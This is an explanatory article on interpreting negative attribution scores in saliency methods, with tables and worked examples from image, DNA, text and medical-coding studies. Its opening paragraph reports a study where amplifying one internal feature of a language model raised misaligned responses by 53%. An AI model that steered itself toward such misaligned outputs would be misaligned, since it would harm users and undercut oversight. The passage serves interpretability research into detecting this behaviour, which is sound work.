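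Features inside a model can also have negative scores. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) score learned internal features, many of which correspond to a recognizable theme. The score estimates how much less likely a given response would become if a feature moved to its average level over many prompts, so a negative score means that the feature made the response less likely. They subtract the scores for an acceptable response from those for an unwanted response to the same prompt, and keep the 100 features with the largest positive difference. They then strengthen or weaken each of these features and check whether the model's behavior changes. Strengthening one feature, linked to provocative language, increased misaligned responses by 53%. They do not select features with large negative differences, which might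 suppress the unwanted behavior.

### A password in 10,000 tokens

Unsigned or not, a token score is of limited use if most of it lands in the wrong place. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a sentence containing a made-up password in a long, unrelated essay and asked language models for the password. After checking that a model had answered correctly, they calculated how much of the total score fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. These are the percentages for Mistral-7B:

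| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| AT2, the best existing method | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own method | 45.3 | 15.4 |

In the longer prompts, every existing method gave irrelevant tokens more than 94% of the score. The new method, which learns how much extra attention on each token would make the answer more likely, gave them about 85%.

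These figures are bad partly because the prompt has thousands of irrelevant tokens, whose tiny scores add up. With gradient times input, an average relevant token still scored about 2.5 times as much as an average token in the prompt. The model may also respond slightly to the essay, in which case some of the scores on irrelevant tokens would describe the model correctly but wouldn't help someone looking for the password.

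The test provides no evidence about negative tokens. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each method's scores to add up to one, which is straightforward for a norm but not for gradient times input. Scores of 3 and −2 already add up to one, but calling them shares of 300% and −200% makes little sense.

Low scores were a fair guide to which tokens a model could do without, up to a point. In a separate test on questions about long documents, Zhang and colleagues deleted tokens from the lowest score upwards. With half the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B was 79.3% accurate using gradient times input, compared with 45.5% when the scores did not distinguish between tokens. With 95% gone, accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 51.2% using the new method. The lowest-scored half of a long document therefore seems largely dispensable, though this could be true of most long documents with short questions.

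### Are the negative words the implausible ones?

Testing whether negative scores mark implausible evidence requires a record of which words people would accept as evidence. Medical coding is one field with such records. Coders read a patient's hospital documents and assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. In the MDACE dataset, they also marked the passages that justify each code in 302 cases.

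In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) used these passages to measure plausibility, which they define as how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how well the explanation reflects the model. Their proposed score multiplies attention by a norm of gradient times input, so it is never negative and can't be used to determine what negative signs mean. In the HETA study, the labels described as human annotations came from two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking.

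None of these studies tests whether the words with negative scores are the ones that people find implausible. A first attempt could use MDACE to calculate signed scores for each code and compare how often they are negative inside and outside the marked passages. If negative scores meant implausible evidence, they should be rare inside those passages.

The comparison would have two weaknesses. The markings are incomplete, since a coder who sees high blood pressure mentioned five times may mark only the first mention. They also cover only evidence for a code. In "no history of diabetes", the word "no" is strong evidence against the diabetes code, so a good model should give it a negative score, but the comparison would treat it as unmarked text. A fair test would also need people to mark the evidence against each code.

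### Swapping in real alternatives

Letters and words can't change gradually, so the most direct way to check a negative score is to replace the token with others that could occur there and run the model again. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, university course notes on attribution, gives the example of a prompt about the capital of France. If "France" matters to the answer "Paris", changing it to "Italy" should change the answer to "Rome". For less obvious cases, a second language model can propose words that fit the sentence, which avoids the unnatural gaps that deletion leaves.

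The output to compare is the log-probability of the original answer, or the difference between its logit and a rival answer's. If nearly every alternative token raises this output, the original token counts against the answer. If some raise it and others lower it, the negative score holds only for certain comparisons, and it is best to name them. For example, "good" may count against a favourable rating compared with "superb" but in favour of it compared with "dull". If nearly every alternative lowers the output, the negative score probably came from the zero vector or from curvature in the model.

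A swap that changes nothing is harder to interpret. The model may not use the token, or another token may carry the same information, as in self-repair. Replacing both tokens at once can distinguish the two cases.

For DNA the check can be complete, because each letter has only three alternatives, so a sequence of 200 letters takes 600 runs of the model. Majdandzic and colleagues point out that the results need no gradient correction, because every altered sequence is a valid input. But *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* notes that single swaps miss interactions between letters, and that the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Testing every pair of changes would take another 179,100 runs, so it makes sense to test pairs only within a suspected motif.

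## What happens when negatively scored features are altered or removed

Photographs can't be tested as completely as DNA sequences. They have thousands of pixels, each with hundreds of possible values, so researchers usually test negative scores on images by replacing many pixels with one chosen value and running the model again. The competing interpretations of a negative score predict different results:

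| If negatively scored features are | Replacing them should |
|---|---|
| irrelevant to the model | leave the output unchanged |
| opposing evidence | raise the output |
| supporting evidence | lower the output |

The predicted effect of altering a feature also depends on the value that replaces it. In the example of a dark ball on a bright background from Smilkov and colleagues, suppose one of the ball's pixels has a brightness of 0.1 and a slope of −2. By linear extrapolation, turning the pixel black raises the "ball" logit by 0.2, and turning it white lowers the logit by 1.8. Gradient times input is −0.2, which is right for the comparison with black. Compared with white, the same pixel supports "ball", as expected, because white pixels would break up the ball.

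The result also depends on which output is measured. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a common test that removes the lowest-scored regions of an image step by step and counts them as non-informative if accuracy holds up. But accuracy can't distinguish between the first two rows of the table. When a model already classifies an image correctly, removing opposing evidence raises its confidence but doesn't change the classification. Stable accuracy also doesn't show that a region lacks information, because the region may be informative but not needed for the classification, like the horse's mane in the earlier example.

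As with small changes, removing a whole feature can move a class's logit and its probability in opposite directions. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, derive the exact condition. If the feature adds $\xi_s$ to the logit of each class $s$, it lowers the probability of class $c$ when

$$e^{\xi_c} < \sum_{s \neq c} \alpha_s\, e^{\xi_s}$$

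Here $\alpha_s$ are the rivals' probabilities without the feature, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without the feature, and the feature adds 1, 3 and 0 to their logits. The left side is 2.7 and the right side is 13.7. Removing the feature lowers the first class's logit by 1 but raises its probability from 0.32 to 0.70.

### Choosing black or white by the sign

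In *A matter of attitude*, Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) chose how to replace pixels according to the sign of their gradients. They split each gradient map for the predicted class into a positive map, which keeps the positive gradients, and a negative map, which keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. If the signs are reliable, turning the pixels in the negative map white should damage the prediction.

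They also defined two maps that take the other classes into account. A pixel is active if the predicted class has the highest logit gradient there, and inactive if it has the lowest. If three classes have logit gradients of 1, 3 and 0 at a pixel, the pixel is active when the second class is predicted, inactive when the third is, and neither when the first is. A small increase in an inactive pixel can't make the predicted class more likely, because that class's logit gradient there can't be above the average over all classes. The gradient can still be positive if every other class's is higher.

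The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. Llorente and colleagues replaced pixels in order of score and recorded the share of predictions that stayed the same. The area under this curve is roughly the average share, so a low value means that the replacements changed the predictions quickly. Turning pixels white gave these areas:

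| Network and images | Unsigned map | Negative map | Inactive map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Basic network, Imagenette | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18, Imagenette | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained, Imagenette | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| ConvNeXt, pre-trained, Imagenette | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The negative map did more damage than the unsigned map in all six cases. The opposite test, which turned the pixels of the positive map black, gave similar results. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the area was 0.11, compared with 0.23 for the unsigned map.

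These networks clearly respond to pixels with negative gradients, but the margin over the unsigned maps is partly a result of the experiment's design. An unsigned map mixes pixels of both signs, so turning its top pixels white lowers the class score through some of them and raises it through others. The experiment also measured only the replacements that hurt the prediction. Turning the negative pixels black should strengthen the prediction, but this would barely show up in a count of changed predictions.

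In a colour photograph, a single pixel can have both positive and negative gradients, because its red, green and blue channels can differ in sign. The positive and negative maps each take the largest value over the three channels. Llorente and colleagues found that about 80% of the pixels were nonzero in each map, so at least 60% must have been nonzero in both. Turning such a pixel white raises all three channels, including those with positive gradients. The signs still predicted the damage well, so the channel with the largest gradient probably has the most effect.

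The active and inactive maps did no better overall than the simpler ones, which surprised Llorente and colleagues. They suggest that changing pixels to pure black or white may be too extreme. This is possible, since the definition of an inactive pixel holds only for small changes.

### Maps made only of negative scores

Huang and Liu tested saliency maps that keep only the negative gradients. They made positive-only, negative-only and absolute versions of five methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The images were everyday photographs from ImageNet-S, photographs of skin lesions, and scenes from Places365, with a different network for each set.

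They used insertion and deletion scores, as Mehrpanah and colleagues did, and a measure of their own, RCAP, which restores pixels to a blank image in steps down to the middle of the ranking. At each step it multiplies the model's confidence by the restored pixels' share of the map's total score. The figures below are ratios to the original maps, averaged over the five methods:

| Images | Measure | Positive only | Negative only | Absolute |
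|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | RCAP (higher is better) | 1.71 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| | Insertion (higher is better) | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Skin lesions | RCAP | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | Insertion | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| | Deletion | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Places365 | RCAP | 2.26 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| | Insertion | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| | Deletion | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.03 |

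The RCAP gains are the most striking figures but the least informative, because setting all scores of one sign to zero concentrates the total score in fewer pixels. This raises RCAP even if the map is no more accurate at locating the object.

Insertion and deletion depend only on the ranking of the pixels. On insertion, the negative-only maps came within 2% of the originals on all three sets, which would be odd if the network ignored pixels with negative gradients. However, pixels of both signs often sit side by side on the same object, so restoring either group may bring back enough of its outline for the network to recognise it. On deletion, removing the positive pixels hurt the prediction sooner than removing the negative ones on the two sets of everyday scenes.

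Huang and Liu used only images that the network classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. These images probably contain little strong evidence against the class, so the study is a better test of whether negative pixels matter than of whether they oppose the class. On the skin lesion images, keeping or dropping pixels of either sign made almost no difference.

### Removing pixels with the answer in hand

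If some negatively scored features are opposing evidence, removing them should sometimes correct a mistake. Ancona and colleagues rejected the assumption that inputs contain no negative evidence and gave an example in which removing the lowest-ranked features raised the logit. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods* (2022), Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues found that such removals can raise a model's accuracy across a whole test set.

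Subramanian and colleagues used gradients of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the true class, so a positive loss gradient is a negative log-probability gradient for the true class. They ranked the most negative loss gradients highest, so their "lowest-ranked" features are the ones that count most against the correct answer.

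Their network for the ten MNIST digits was 99.03% accurate on the original images. They replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with the dataset's average value and got these accuracies, in per cent:

| Pixels replaced | At random | Lowest absolute gradient | Lowest-ranked by signed gradient | Lowest-ranked by gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 50% | 73.0 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
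| 90% | 20.5 | 77.2 | 89.2 | 98.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the pixels, chosen by the signed ranking, eliminated more than half of the network's errors. A singing detector for audio recordings also improved under some settings.

The accuracy gain depends on knowing the correct label. Suppose the network misclassifies a 7 as a 1. The loss gradient is computed with the correct label, so it identifies the pixels that count against "7", and replacing them pushes the network towards the right digit. Without the label, we would have to use the predicted class, "1", and the same procedure would remove the evidence against "1" and reinforce the mistake. The result supports the idea that these pixels are opposing evidence, but it doesn't provide a way to make a classifier more accurate in use, when the correct label is unknown.

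In a simpler version with only the digits 0 and 1, Subramanian and colleagues replaced 782 of the 784 pixels. Accuracy was still 99.5% with the signed ranking, compared with 55.0% when the two remaining pixels were random. The label explains little of this, because ranking by absolute value still gave 97.5%, and that ranking is the same whichever label is correct. With two classes, the log-probability gradients are proportional to each other with opposite signs, so their absolute values give the same order. The two remaining pixels were near the centre for a 1 and off-centre for a 0, which was apparently enough for the network to tell the digits apart.

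Replacing the highest-ranked 30% of pixels in images of these two digits reduced accuracy to 67.1% with the absolute ranking and 43.5% with the signed one. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the signed removals were pushing images into the wrong class.

### Why the model never sees a gap

Llorente and colleagues point out that no pixel value can be deleted, because the network still computes with whatever replaces it. The choice of replacement can have a large effect. When Subramanian and colleagues replaced pixels with white instead of the average, the results for the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels swapped. The network still classified one image of a 1 correctly after they replaced the lowest-ranked 90% of pixels with the average. When they used white, it classified the image as a 0, although the same central white pixels remained. They suspect that the result depends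 mostly on whether the edges between light and dark survive. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn that insertion and deletion curves both depend on the value used for a missing feature.

Altered images are also unlike the images the model was trained on. If half of a photograph is replaced with flat grey, the output may change because the image is unusual, not because the missing half mattered to the prediction. This affects all three predictions in the table at the start. For example, a fall in the output may suggest that the removed features supported it, even if greying out any area of the same size would have caused the same fall.

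Redundant features cause the opposite error. Suppose a classifier of film reviews looks for the words "dull" and "boring". Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the words are present and 0 if not, and let the logit for "favourable" be

$$S = 3 - 2\min(1,\, a + b)$$

| Words in the review | Logit |
|---|---|
| "dull" and "boring" | 1 |
| "dull" only | 1 |
| "boring" only | 1 |
| neither | 3 |

In a review with both words, deleting either one leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem irrelevant if words were tested one at a time. Deleting both raises the logit by 2. The raw gradients are also zero, because $a + b$ is already above 1. Integrated gradients, with a review containing neither word as the baseline, gives each word a score of −1. These scores correctly mark both words as opposing evidence, although they don't match the effect of deleting either word alone.

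Removing a feature with a score of zero can also change the output. Cai and colleagues give the example of the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the input (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero raises the output from 0 to 1, but setting both to zero leaves it at 0. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gives both features a score of zero, because their effects cancel at every point on the line from the reference to the input.

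### Training a new model on what is left

In 2019 Hooker and others proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to address the problem that altered images differ from those a network was trained on. ROAR removes the highest-scored features from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. If the new network still does well, informative features must have survived the removal. ROAR therefore measures what information the remaining features contain, whereas a removal test on a fixed model measures what that model uses.

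Hooker and others found that many popular methods did no better than random scores. Cai and colleagues reproduced this result and attributed much of it to negative scores. Removing features from the top of a signed ranking leaves features with negative scores in place, and these may be highly informative. The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks retrained on a tenth of each image's pixels, chosen by integrated gradients. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

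| Images | All pixels | Random tenth | Lowest-scored tenth | Highest-scored tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.0 | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| STL-10 | 80.9 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

On the first two sets, the lowest-scored pixels were far more useful than random ones. This may be because negative scores fall on strokes that the digit shares with another digit it could be mistaken for. In Cai and colleagues' pictures, the pixels with negative scores form a 1 in one image of a 7 and a 4 in an image of a 9.

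But the removal procedure makes these strokes more informative. Suppose there are equally many 1s and 7s, and a vertical stroke appears in every 1 and in half of the 7s. In the original images, a digit with the stroke is a 7 one time in three. The stroke scores positive in the map for "1", so the procedure deletes it from the 1s. It scores negative in the map for "7", so it stays in the 7s. Afterwards, every digit that still has the stroke is a 7. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this and call it the Sign issue.

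The 97% on MNIST therefore does not measure how informative the negative pixels originally were. It is still evidence against the idea that negative scores fall on empty or random parts of the image, because the leak requires a feature that two classes share.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scored features instead of removing them. The methods then rank in the order theory suggests, with integrated gradients ahead of SmoothGrad and the raw gradient. But keeping features also leaks the class, in the opposite way to removing them. The vertical stroke now stays in the 1s and disappears from the 7s, so its presence identifies a 1 with certainty.

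The other proposed fix ranks features by the magnitude of their scores, so it removes features with strong scores of either sign. In one illustration, retraining after this removal gave an accuracy 6% below that of random removal, so the features with large negative scores held information the new network could use. Ignoring the sign may also explain why squared gradients did well in the original retraining study.

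Ranking features by magnitude can make a removal test too easy. Cai and colleagues removed 90% of each MNIST image by the magnitude of integrated gradients, then retrained only the network's last layer. Accuracy was 11.35% in all five runs. MNIST images are mostly black, so the procedure had probably erased every stroke and left a blank image.

### Ordinary and robust networks

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained one new network on the top-ranked pixels and another on the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that the top-ranked pixels are more informative.

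The main experiments ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever less than about 40% of each image remained, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. For robust networks, which are trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image, the result was consistently positive.

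An appendix experiment ranked pixels by the signed gradient multiplied by the sign of the pixel's value. If negative scores marked uninformative pixels, the top-ranked pixels should have been clearly more informative than the bottom-ranked ones. For an ordinary network on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, this ranking did no better than a random one, so the most negative pixels were about as informative as the most positive. For robust networks, the top-ranked pixels were more informative at every level of pixel removal. On CIFAR-10, the signed ranking did better than the absolute one for an ordinary ResNet when less than half of the image remained, and robust networks did better still.

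The appendix is inconsistent on this point, because its introduction states that signed gradients fail the test for both kinds of network. If the detailed results are right, a negative gradient in a robust network is some evidence that a pixel is less informative than one with a positive gradient. This is much weaker than showing that the pixel is irrelevant, and choosing pixels by class causes leaks that affect both sides of the comparison.

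Retraining has other limits. Shah and colleagues describe a dataset in which every feature is positive for one class and negative for the other. Any single feature is enough to identify the class, so removing the rest has no effect and the test can't rank the features. They also have to assume that the new networks learn the same features as the old one. Huang and Liu object that training settings add further uncertainty. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern across several settings and architectures, which partly answers this objection. Without retraining, their results varied between architectures.

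### Logic gates and planted digits

It helps to know in advance which features matter. Schwenke and Atzmueller built 21 logical datasets where this is known, using the rules AND, OR and exclusive OR, and measured how often a method scored an input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

One study compared three ways of handling negative scores: leaving them as they were, setting them to zero, and taking absolute values. Taking absolute values worked best for integrated gradients, which means many of its negative scores fell on inputs that were needed. Setting negative scores to zero worked best for KernelSHAP and for DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input.

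The second finding is weaker than it looks because setting negative scores to zero can remove errors from the count. The test counts an error only when a needed input scores below an irrelevant one. If the needed input scores −2 and the irrelevant one −1, that is an error, but once both are set to zero, they tie and the test no longer counts it. Even with the best treatment of its negative scores, integrated gradients made at least one such error in about a quarter of the examples. KernelSHAP did so in 40% to 45%, depending on how the average weights the classes.

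Schwenke and Atzmueller also removed every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant one, and trained new networks on the rest. The new networks got 22 to 54 percentage points more answers right, depending on the method, than can be worked out from the remaining inputs using the logical rules. Guessing the more likely answers accounted for part of this excess, but 4 to 21 points remained. The networks must have inferred part of the answer from which inputs were missing. For example, if a method gives low scores only to inputs that are switched on, then every missing input was on.

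Shah and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other. The digit was equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the whole pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet for ordinary networks, the gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit.

When the digit was always at the top, the gradients in the bottom half became weak. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients also mark places where a digit could have been. A pixel in the pattern can therefore have a strong negative gradient because a stroke there would lower the class score, even though removing what is there makes no difference. In this sense the whole pattern is irrelevant to the prediction, including its pixels with positive gradients. The gradients of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

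### Testing one feature

A test of a single feature should start with several replacement values, including the one implied by the score (zero for gradient times input, the reference point for integrated gradients). Values from other real examples are useful because they are less likely to make the input look strange. For pixels, both a darker and a brighter value are worth trying. As in the earlier checks, the output to record is the log-probability or the difference between two logits.

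The next step is to replace the feature together with others that might carry the same information, such as neighbouring pixels, a synonym or a strongly correlated measurement. Comparing the two results separates cases that look the same when features change one at a time:

| Feature replaced alone | Replaced with related features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| no change | no change | the model doesn't use these features for this input, at least for the values tried |
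| no change | output rises | redundant opposing evidence, like "dull" and "boring" |
| no change | output falls | redundant supporting evidence |
| output rises | output rises | the feature is opposing evidence |
| output changes | no change | the model compares the features with each other, as in $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ |

Finally, the effect of replacing negatively scored features can be compared with the effect of replacing random ones. For a group of 50 negatively scored pixels, one can replace 19 random groups of 50 in the same way. If the negatively scored group were no different from the random groups, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only about one time in 20. The random groups should resemble the negatively scored group in brightness and position, because replacing the centre of a digit affects the output more than replacing an empty corner.

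Some maps fail this comparison. When Cai and colleagues applied integrated gradients to SwinT, an attention-based image network, removing pixels by score gave almost the same results as removing them at random, whether they started with the highest or the lowest scores. A negative score in such a map provides very little information about the pixel. If removing a feature has a clearly larger effect than removing random groups, the model uses that feature. But a suppressor would also pass this test, so labelled data are needed to determine whether the feature is informative.
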